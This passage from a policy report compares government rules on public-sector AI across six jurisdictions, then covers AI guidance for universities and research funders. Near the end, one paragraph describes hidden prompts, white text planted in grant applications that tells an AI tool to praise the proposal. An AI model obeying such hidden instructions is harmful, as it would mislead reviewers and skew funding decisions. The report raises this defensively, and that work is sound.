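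Disclosure could also reduce trust. The OECD warns that people may see more risk in government AI as they become more aware of it, and that some groups may react more strongly than others. A claimant who had assumed an official read every page may be unhappy to learn that a tool chose which pages to show first. None of these surveys tested how people respond to such a notice, so they don't show whether disclosure raises or lowers trust overall.

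If people learn that officials approve AI output without checking it, they are right to trust the agency less. Public trust is therefore a poor target for a transparency rule, because an agency could raise its score by revealing less or offering vague reassurance. It would be better to measure whether people know when AI has affected them and can get a mistake corrected.

Agencies could find out fairly cheaply. A department could tell every applicant that it uses AI and that a human makes the final decision, and also tell a randomly chosen group how staff check the output. It could then compare how well each group understood the process, how many asked for a review, and how many of those reviews found an error.

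## How do other governments regulate their own use of AI?

Canada, Britain, the United States and New Zealand govern their departments' use of AI much as Australia does, mainly through instructions or guidance from the executive. The European Union (EU) has gone further, with a statute that binds public bodies as well as companies. Canada, Britain and the United States publish more than Australia about individual AI systems, though their records are often late or incomplete.

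The table compares the governments on the same five questions. It covers rules written for AI or automated systems, which apply alongside privacy, equality and administrative law.

| | Legal force | Uses covered | Assessment before deployment | Publication | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Binding policy | AI uses that meet any of five criteria | Impact assessment with three ratings | A general statement from each agency | No set penalty |
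| Canada | Binding directive | Automated systems that make or support administrative decisions, with or without AI | Scored questionnaire with four impact levels | The results for each system | Administrative measures against the department |
| United Kingdom | Binding policy for central government | Algorithmic tools that significantly influence public decisions or deal with the public | None under the transparency standard | A record for each tool | Possible loss of funding approval |
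| United States | Binding memo, plus a statute on inventories | Most AI for the inventory; "high-impact" AI for the stricter rules | Testing and an impact assessment for high-impact AI | A yearly inventory of uses | The agency must stop the use or grant a waiver |
| European Union | Statute | Banned uses and a list of high-risk uses | Fundamental rights impact assessment, from December 2027 | An entry in an EU database, from December 2027 | Orders from regulators; each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
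| New Zealand | Voluntary charter and guidance | Algorithms and AI, according to risk | Recommended | Plain-language explanations, for agencies that sign the charter | None |

### Canada's scored assessment

Canada has the oldest of these regimes. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees the public service, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making that took effect in April 2019. According to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, it applies to "AI or other automated systems" that make or support administrative decisions, so it also covers systems that follow fixed rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists examples of such decisions, including assessing benefit applications and launching an investigation into someone's conduct. The directive applies even if the system does only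 part of the work.

Before a system goes live, the department completes an online Algorithmic Impact Assessment, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Each answer earns points, and the risk score, as a percentage of the maximum possible, determines the system's impact level.

| Level | Risk score | Likely effect of the decisions | Examples of what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Minor, brief and reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
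| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The same, but experts must review the system |
| III | 51–75% | High, continuing and hard to reverse | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A human must make the final decision, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available for them, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%. A system that scores 58% would start at Level III, but with strong safeguards it would fall to about 49% and Level II. Australia is stricter here, because safeguards do not reduce an agency's duties. But Canadian teams answer specific questions and the tool adds up the points, so they have less room to be optimistic about risk than teams using Australia's ratings, although a questionnaire can miss dangers its questions don't cover.

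The bigger difference is that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the final results of the assessment before putting a system into production. They must also update the results on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Unlike Australia's policy, the directive requires departments to notify the people affected before making decisions about them.

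Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025 and gave existing systems until June 2026 to meet the new requirements. Officials had earlier circulated a draft, Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which set out the old and new wording side by side. Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) tells departments to familiarise themselves with the directive before adopting AI.

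Compliance has been patchy. In 2024 researchers at Western University in Ontario counted 303 automated tools in Canada's federal government, whose website then listed only 18 impact assessments. Many of the tools probably did not need an assessment, because they predated the rules or had nothing to do with administrative decisions, but it is hard to believe that only 18 needed one. Canada has since added a public register of AI uses across federal agencies, so outsiders can now look for systems that should have an assessment but don't.

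### Britain's transparency records

Britain concentrates on publishing information about the tools its public bodies use. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from November 2021, gives these bodies a template for explaining what a tool does, how it works and how it affects decisions. The government publishes the completed records together on its main website. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI site, reports that the standard became mandatory for central government in 2025 and that Estonia has translated and piloted it.

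The mandate covers all departments, and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. In *Public Sector*, a written answer to Parliament, Clark (2025), then a minister, explained that the standard applies to tools that significantly influence public decisions or interact directly with the public. The standard does not require a department to assess a tool's risks before using it, but other law does, such as the data protection rules on high-risk processing.

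Another minister explained in *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026) that the government enforces the standard through budget requests. A team seeking money for a tool within scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. The DTA's AI policy has no comparable condition. Australia already reviews major digital proposals before Cabinet funds them, so it could add one fairly easily. However, the British condition does not apply to teams that need no new money.

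The number of records has grown quickly from a low base:

- 33 in early 2025;
- more than 70 by July 2025;
- 125 by February 2026;
- more than 130 by May 2026.

HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026) states that the UK government met its target of publishing records for all identified tools in departments by the end of 2025. The target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and excluded arm's-length bodies, which run many public services. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* reports that the science and technology department, which manages the standard, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee it knew some expected records were missing. Only 11 records mentioned fraud.

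Nobody knows what share of AI tools the records cover because, as Murray acknowledged, no single reporting system counts every tool in use. The science and technology department now asks other departments twice a year to list new tools within scope. The British public can still read more than 130 records about particular tools, while Australians have only general statements.

In December 2024 The Guardian reported on an internal analysis of a machine-learning model that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to flag requests for advance welfare payments as possible fraud. The analysis found that the model selected people at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said staff still made the final decisions. The analysis became public through a freedom of information request by campaigners, not through the transparency standard.

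#### Beyond central government

Local councils deliver many British services, but the standard is only recommended for them. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 officials, practitioners and specialists between June and August 2025, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. Some described council staff secretly pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, although under national guidance, civil servants should never do so. One interviewee reported more than a thousand ChatGPT users a month on a council's network. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but Australia has a similar division between national rules and local services.

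Some British politicians want a law on public-sector use of AI. In September 2026 Open Rights Group, in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, described this use as "opaque" and "unaccountable" and asked the government to regulate it in line with human rights. Members of Parliament from three parties wrote forewords to the group's report. Open Rights Group campaigns for such rules, so its criticism is unsurprising, but the Public Accounts Committee had already made a similar complaint about transparency.

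### American inventories and "high-impact" AI

The main American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. Its memo of April 2025, known as M-25-21, applies the strictest rules to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. For such a use, an agency must:

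- test the AI before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor performance and possible harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight;
- offer people a way to appeal or seek a remedy;
- seek feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. This requirement is firmer than any in Australia's policy.

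An agency's chief AI officer can issue a written waiver of a requirement for a particular use of AI, for example if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which creates a conflict similar to the one that arises when an Australian agency gives one executive both jobs.

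The April 2025 memo replaced one from the Biden administration that had required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The new list of minimum practices still includes appeals but omits the notice requirement. As in Australia, people may therefore have a right to challenge a decision but not know that AI played a part in it.

A 2022 US law requires most federal agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. In 2024, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and identified 227 that could affect people's rights or safety. Weatherall and colleagues want Australia to publish a similar inventory. The US inventories leave out intelligence agencies and classified systems, and agencies may withhold sensitive details.

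In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined the AI inventories of 20 US agencies and found comprehensive information in only five. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as missing data on the stage a project had reached. A government shutdown delayed the 2025 inventories until early 2026. The auditor could find the gaps and errors in the earlier inventories because it had a list to check. Australia's Auditor-General will be able to check agencies' internal registers in the same way, but journalists and researchers will not.

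### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies directly in all 27 member states. A public body that uses an AI system is a "deployer" under the Act. If it develops the system for its own use, it is also a "provider" and has the same heavier duties as a manufacturer. The Act excludes military, defence and national security uses.

Some uses of AI have been illegal in the European Union since 2 February 2025, including harmful social scoring and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. Australia's AI policy does not ban any uses.

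A longer list of uses is high-risk. It includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A public body that deploys a high-risk system must:

- carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use and notify the regulator of the results;
- register its use in an EU database, most of which the public can search;
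- assign human oversight to competent, trained people;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

People also gain a right to an explanation if a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them. Australia's government has said it is considering this kind of right.

#### When do the duties start?

The high-risk duties for this list have not begun. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For systems already in use before the duties start, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An Australian agency that assesses a new benefits tool under version 2.0 is therefore doing something the AI Act does not yet require.

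Companies that breach the EU's rules for high-risk AI face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far fines apply to its public bodies. Regulators can still order a public body to correct a system or stop using it, which no Australian regulator can do under the AI policy.

#### What the Dutch found

It is too early to judge compliance with the high-risk duties, so the best evidence comes from individual countries. The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms and some of the most thorough audits. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey in which 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of the systems were in the public register, partly because registration was largely voluntary at the time. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more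 than half of the systems.

Older law has sometimes been more effective. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to identify people likely to commit welfare or tax fraud. The judges held that the legislation authorising it breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the system was too opaque to check. Australia has no national human rights act, so a claimant there would need a different argument, such as discrimination or a lack of legal authority.

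### New Zealand

New Zealand relies on voluntary commitments. Agencies that sign its 2020 Algorithm Charter promise to explain in plain English how algorithms inform their decisions, to manage bias and to give people a way to challenge those decisions. They apply the charter according to the likelihood and seriousness of harm. The charter has no strict definition of "algorithm", so that it can cover simple rules as well as AI. A review the government commissioned in 2021 found strong support among the agencies that had signed, but some struggled to put the commitments into practice and no central body oversaw them.

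The government added a Public Service AI Framework in early 2025. It sets out principles and is also non-binding. Australia's policy, as written, is stronger than either document.

### One welfare tool under six regimes

A national welfare agency might train a model on past cases and use it to rank current claims by the chance of an overpayment. Officials would review the claims at the top of the list and decide each one themselves, but the ranking would still determine which people have to find old payslips.

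In **Australia**, the rules cover the tool because it uses personal data. A careful team would probably rate it high-risk, since a biased ranking could expose thousands of people to unjustified reviews. The agency would then have to tell the Digital Transformation Agency and have a board or senior executive oversee the tool. A claimant could learn from the agency's transparency statement that the agency uses AI in compliance work, but probably not that a model had ranked their claim.

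In **Canada**, the rules would cover the agency's model even though officials make the decisions, because they apply to partial automation and the government lists opening an investigation as an example of an administrative decision. The agency would have to publish the assessment before launch. If the model were rated Level III, a human would have to make the final decision, as already happens here, though it is less clear whether that means the decision on the claim or the decision to review it.

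In **Britain**, the tool would need a public record if it significantly influenced decisions, which a ranking surely does. The record might contain little detail. HM Treasury notes that officials are working on how the exemptions should apply to sensitive tools, such as those for detecting fraud. Caution is reasonable because publishing the warning signs would help people evade them. But the agency could publish the tool's purpose, error rate and bias test results without revealing how to avoid detection.

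In the **United States**, the rules depend on whether a federal agency or a state runs the benefit. The Social Security Administration, a federal agency, would have to list the tool in its inventory and decide whether the ranking is a "principal basis" for a significant action. An agency that wanted to avoid the extra work could say that the official's review is the real basis. If a state ran the benefit, as states do with unemployment insurance, the OMB memo would not apply. This is a serious gap, as Michigan showed between 2013 and 2015, when an automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud.

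Under the **EU**'s AI Act, the tool would probably be high-risk because it helps the agency decide whose benefits to reduce or reclaim. The Act exempts some systems that perform only preparatory tasks, but this tool wouldn't qualify because it profiles people. From December 2027, an agency launching the tool would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, register it and inform claimants. If the agency launched the tool in 2026 and didn't significantly change its design, it would have until August 2030 to meet these requirements.

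In **New Zealand**, an agency that had signed the charter would have promised to explain the tool and check it for bias. A claimant could complain if the agency broke that promise, but could not enforce it.

If the agency replaced the model with a fixed formula, as in Robodebt, the American memo and the EU's AI Act would generally not apply, for the same reason that Australia's policy wouldn't. Canada's directive would still apply in full. Britain's standard and New Zealand's charter might also apply, depending on how complex or risky the formula was. Canada's scope is the most useful feature for Australia to copy, because Australia's worst automated failure was caused by a formula.

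An assessment can also lead a government to abandon a tool of this kind. The city of Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. It consulted experts and a council of welfare recipients, tested the model for bias and adjusted it to reduce that bias. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, new biases appeared and the model did no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it. Amsterdam found these problems only by running the model on live cases, which suggests that a form completed at the design stage is not enough, in Australia or elsewhere.

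### Where Australia ranks

The broadest comparison is the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which scored 135 countries and jurisdictions out of 100. Australia came 23rd overall but did less well on AI in public services, one of the index's five dimensions.

| Country | Overall rank | Overall score | Score for AI in public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 7 | 67.3 | 64.9 |
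| Australia | 23 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Canada | 25 | 55.1 | 70.8 |
| United States | 27 | 53.3 | 62.1 |
| New Zealand | 39 | 45.8 | 46.2 |

Australia scores slightly higher than Canada overall but 16 points lower on public services, where Canada ranks third in the index and Australia 19th. This fits the comparison above, since Canada has long had a directive requiring departments to assess systems and publish the results.

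Researchers in each country collected evidence of government policies, how governments carried them out and what civil society groups did. Policies and their implementation make up 60% of the score for each dimension, and civil society makes up 10%. The other 30% comes from existing data on general conditions, such as the rule of law and access to public information. Rich democracies do well on these conditions whatever their AI rules. Australia, for example, scored 82 on general conditions but 49 on AI policy.

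Adams and colleagues then deduct between 4% and 10% from countries whose governments have reportedly used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass facial recognition. The published scores imply a deduction of 4% for Australia and Canada, 7% for Britain and the United States, and nothing for New Zealand. Reports of misuse are easier to find in countries with a free press, as the researchers acknowledge, so some countries may lose points partly because they are more open.

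The index also gives credit for some rules that do less than their scores suggest. The researchers list Australia's 2024 national assurance framework among several "notable public procurement mandates", although its advice on procurement is voluntary. They count the EU's AI Act as a binding framework, although most of its duties on public bodies have not yet begun. The public-service measures exclude the Act and other EU laws, and EU members' scores on them range from 78 for France to 22 for Croatia, so members' rules for their own departments differ widely even though they share the Act.

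Worldwide, Adams and colleagues found that only 18% of countries had a framework for disclosing government algorithms, the lowest figure for any of the 17 policy topics they studied. Across all topics, they found evidence that governments had acted on 55% of the frameworks they had adopted. Training courses and workshops were the most common form of action. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body.

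The data end on 30 September 2025, so Australia gets no credit for version 2.0 of its policy. The next edition will cover the two years to September 2027.

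## How do other countries guide universities and researchers?

TEQSA enforces general standards and advises universities on how to meet them now that students have AI. England's regulator does much the same, but it gave detailed advice later and recommends supervised assessment more openly. Research funders' rules for peer reviewers have become similar across countries, but their rules for applicants still differ.

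### England's regulator

The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates higher education in England, set out its general approach to AI in June 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education* (2026). It preferred principles to detailed rules. In *Embracing innovation in higher education*, the OfS said it did not require any "particular scale or form of AI use".

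More specific advice came on 11 November 2026, over two years after TEQSA had asked every provider for an action plan. The OfS and Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching and leadership, gathered evidence for *Making AI work for students* (2026) through interviews, workshops and roundtables from June to September. Debbie McVitty, who edits the policy site Wonkhe, counted 91 students or student representatives among more than 300 participants, from at least 127 institutions (McVitty, 2026, *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*).

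The OfS registers more than 400 providers, so most did not take part, whereas TEQSA heard from all the providers it registers. But TEQSA received plans that institutions had written for their regulator, while the OfS heard from students and lecturers, who are better placed to know whether anyone follows such plans.

The findings on unsupervised work and AI detectors match those in TEQSA's papers. The Office for Students therefore expects that secure assessments "will often be the most effective". *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) gives the example of the University of Bath's two-lane model, which is similar to Sydney's.

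Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reported that England's regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), was urging universities to consider in-person and closed-book exams. TEQSA's experts are warier of timed exams and give more advice on where in a degree to place secure tasks, which is closer to what universities need. McVitty thought advice on how to change would be much more useful than advice on what to achieve, and called the examples of practice "minimal".

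#### What the OfS can enforce

The November guidance is advisory, but it relates to binding conditions of registration. In *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026), the OfS says it wrote the guidance because participants wanted to know how those conditions apply to AI. Under the most relevant one, condition B4, assessments must be valid and reliable, and providers must design them to minimise opportunities for misconduct. Wonkhe's *You can’t hold me to rules you never explained* asked how providers could do that when nobody was sure what counted as misconduct with AI.

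The OfS can fine a university up to £500,000 or 2% of its relevant income, whichever is higher, for breaching a condition. TEQSA will be able to fine providers for breaching the Threshold Standards only if Parliament passes the November bill. England therefore has the stronger penalty, though Australia asked universities earlier and more thoroughly what they were doing.

Fleming and Harrison-Graves argue that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation. *Verifiable judgment*, an essay published by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, instead calls on the OfS to make AI assessment policy "an auditable condition of provider registration", so that universities could no longer interpret guidance as they liked.

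### Britain's quality agency and the Russell Group

Most universities now have an AI policy, but the Quality Assurance Agency (QAA) concludes in *The Perfect Storm* (2026) that the main problem is the gap between policy and practice. The QAA, a charity that reviews universities in Britain and abroad, searched 173 of its review reports for references to AI and held discussions with 26 students and 74 staff. One staff member described a programme where students got into trouble in one module for something that was allowed in another.

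In surveys that the QAA cites, 81% of students in 2026 agreed that their university had a clear policy on AI in assessed work, up from 63% in 2024. The students in the QAA's discussions still found the rules confusing. An auditor who read only the policy would miss this confusion, and would also need to compare the instructions for a sample of assessments.

The QAA also found "no appetite for formal regulation" among the staff. This is weak evidence against regulation, since the participants were volunteers from QAA member institutions, which would have to follow any new rules. The QAA itself offers universities the kind of support the participants asked for. Students were more concerned about enforcement and wanted effective deterrents for classmates who broke the rules. Several staff members suggested learning from other countries, including Australia.

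Some British universities had agreed on a common position long before this. In July 2023, four months before TEQSA's first paper on assessment, the Russell Group of 24 research-intensive universities published five principles. Its members undertook to:

- help students and staff become AI-literate;
- equip staff to support students' use of AI;
- adapt teaching and assessment to include ethical use, and support equal access;
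- uphold academic rigour and integrity;
- share good practice.

The principles committed university leaders to teaching with AI when some institutions were still considering bans. But they set no minimum for secure assessment, and no outside body checks whether members follow them.

### China's numerical limits

Some Chinese universities cap the share of a final-year thesis that detection software may attribute to AI, at 20% in some cases and 40% in others. TEQSA's experts advise against this approach. A student whose thesis exceeds the cap may have to revise it before graduating. The universities set these caps, which vary by institution and subject.

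A numerical cap is clear, unlike the rules many British students face. But it relies on the same unreliable detectors and creates a market for tools that reword text to lower the score. A student could still pass with an argument taken entirely from a chatbot if the text was reworded.

### What grant applicants may do

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) offer non-binding advice to researchers, universities and funders. The Commission published the third version on 8 May 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines on responsible use* (2026). The guidelines list TEQSA's web page on AI among the guidance their drafters analysed.

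The most useful idea in the European Commission's guidelines is the distinction between basic and "substantial" use of AI. Basic editorial help is not substantial, but using AI to review the literature, find a research gap or develop a hypothesis could be. The Commission wants funders to ask applicants to declare substantial use. A funder that followed the guidelines would learn of it from the application, whereas the ARC has to ask separately.

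British funders issued the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* (2023) in September 2023 and revised it in June 2026. The signatories include UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, and large charities such as Wellcome and Cancer Research UK. The revised version adds examples of what applicants may and may not do. Wellcome's own rules, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, forbid applicants to generate even a section of an application without human involvement and require them to disclose substantive AI use on the form.

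Wellcome promises not to use these answers when it assesses the application. Australian funders could make the same promise, because applicants have a reason to stay silent about using AI. The European Commission cites research suggesting that readers may rate a text's quality lower when they know AI helped write it.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, are stricter. Under a policy that took effect in September 2025, they do not regard an application substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. The same policy limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit is easier to enforce than the originality rule because officials cannot reliably detect AI use. UKRI also announced changes to its assessment process from October 2026, citing generative AI and growing demand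 for funding.

Canada's three federal funding agencies take an approach closer to Australia's. Their joint November 2024 guidance lets applicants use AI and holds the named applicants accountable for everything they submit.

### Where the rules for reviewers agree

Funders reached similar conclusions about peer review within a few months of each other. The NIH barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques on 23 June 2023. Australia was also among the first, with NHMRC and the ARC following within two weeks. The British funders followed in September. All of them were worried about confidentiality. Cancer Research UK's *Joint approach to generative AI in funding applications* (2023) warned that reviewers' use of AI could also endanger intellectual property and trust in peer review.

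Funders now differ mainly on minor uses of AI by reviewers. In April 2026 the ARC and NHMRC began to let reviewers use AI to improve the wording of their comments. Two months later the Research Funders Policy Group repeated that reviewers must not enter confidential applications into any AI tool. The ARC's explicit ban on entering application material covers only public tools. The European Commission lets reviewers look up a concept with AI, but advises them not to use it to understand the main elements of a paper.

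The European guidelines also address a newer danger, hidden prompts. An applicant could use white text on a white page to tell an AI tool to praise the proposal. Human readers would not see the text, but a reviewer who broke the rules by asking a chatbot for a summary might receive a flattering one. The European Commission advises funders to prohibit hidden prompts where relevant and to build safeguards into their systems.

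The table compares the rules. The consequences include general sanctions for research misconduct, because few funders have penalties specific to AI.

| | Applicants | Reviewers | Disclosure by applicants | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (ARC) | May use AI; answer for all content | May polish a drafted assessment | When the ARC asks | Discarded assessment; lost funding; exclusion, normally for up to five years |
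| European Commission guidelines | May use AI; remain responsible | Should avoid substantial use | Substantial use | None, as the guidelines are non-binding |
| British funders | May use AI within limits | Must not enter applications into AI tools | Wellcome requires it for substantive use | Each funder decides |
| United States (NIH) | May not rely on AI for substantial parts | May not use AI to analyse applications or write critiques | No general declaration | Lost funding; referral for research misconduct |
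| Canada | May use AI; answer for all content | May not use public AI tools to evaluate applications | General duty to acknowledge sources | Lost funding; temporary or permanent exclusion |

British funders set different penalties for misusing generative AI. Cancer Research UK's *Use of generative AI in funding applications* allows the charity to stop an application or a grant, or to restrict someone from future peer review. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows indefinite bans on applying. Australia is milder, normally limiting bans to five years, but a long ban deters few people if funders can rarely prove misuse.

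### Does national guidance change what universities do?

There is little evidence that regulators' guidance changes how universities assess students, and none that separates its effect from that of the technology. *The Perfect Storm* reports that in HEPI's surveys, the share of British students who said AI had changed how their university assessed them rose from 32% in 2024 to 65% in 2026. The rise came before the OfS published its November guidance. Australian universities might also have changed many assessments without TEQSA.

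In HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), 94% of the 1,054 full-time undergraduates surveyed used generative AI to help with assessed work. British universities already had the Russell Group's principles and advice from the QAA, but the survey doesn't show that this guidance was useless. The technology alone gave universities a strong reason to act.

"Changed" may also refer to minor changes. For example, a university that adds a cover sheet on which students declare their use of AI has changed its assessment, but it knows little more about who did the work. The QAA's reviewers found two-lane models more often in universities' plans than in established practice.

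A good study would compare assessments in the same subjects, such as accounting and history, at similar universities in Australia and England. Researchers could use old course outlines to calculate what share of each degree's marks came from secure tasks before ChatGPT, then repeat the calculation every year. Suppose the share rose from 30% to 50% in Australia and from 30% to 40% in England while only Australia had detailed advice from its regulator, TEQSA. The extra ten percentage points would be a first estimate of TEQSA's effect, though funding, student numbers and much else also differ between the two countries.

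The study would also need to test whether the new assessments work. One way is to submit AI answers for marking, as researchers at the University of Reading did with ChatGPT in five undergraduate modules. Markers missed 94% of the AI answers and on average gave them half a grade more than real students' work. Repeating the test with current models, before and after a university reforms its assessments, would show whether the reform had made cheating harder.

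TEQSA could produce stronger evidence on whether a regulator's attention speeds up reform. In 2027, it could check how a randomly chosen half of providers had carried out their action plans, leave the rest until 2028, and compare the two groups' progress in between. Funders could run a similar trial by giving some applicants Wellcome's promise about disclosure and others the usual form, then comparing how many disclose using AI.
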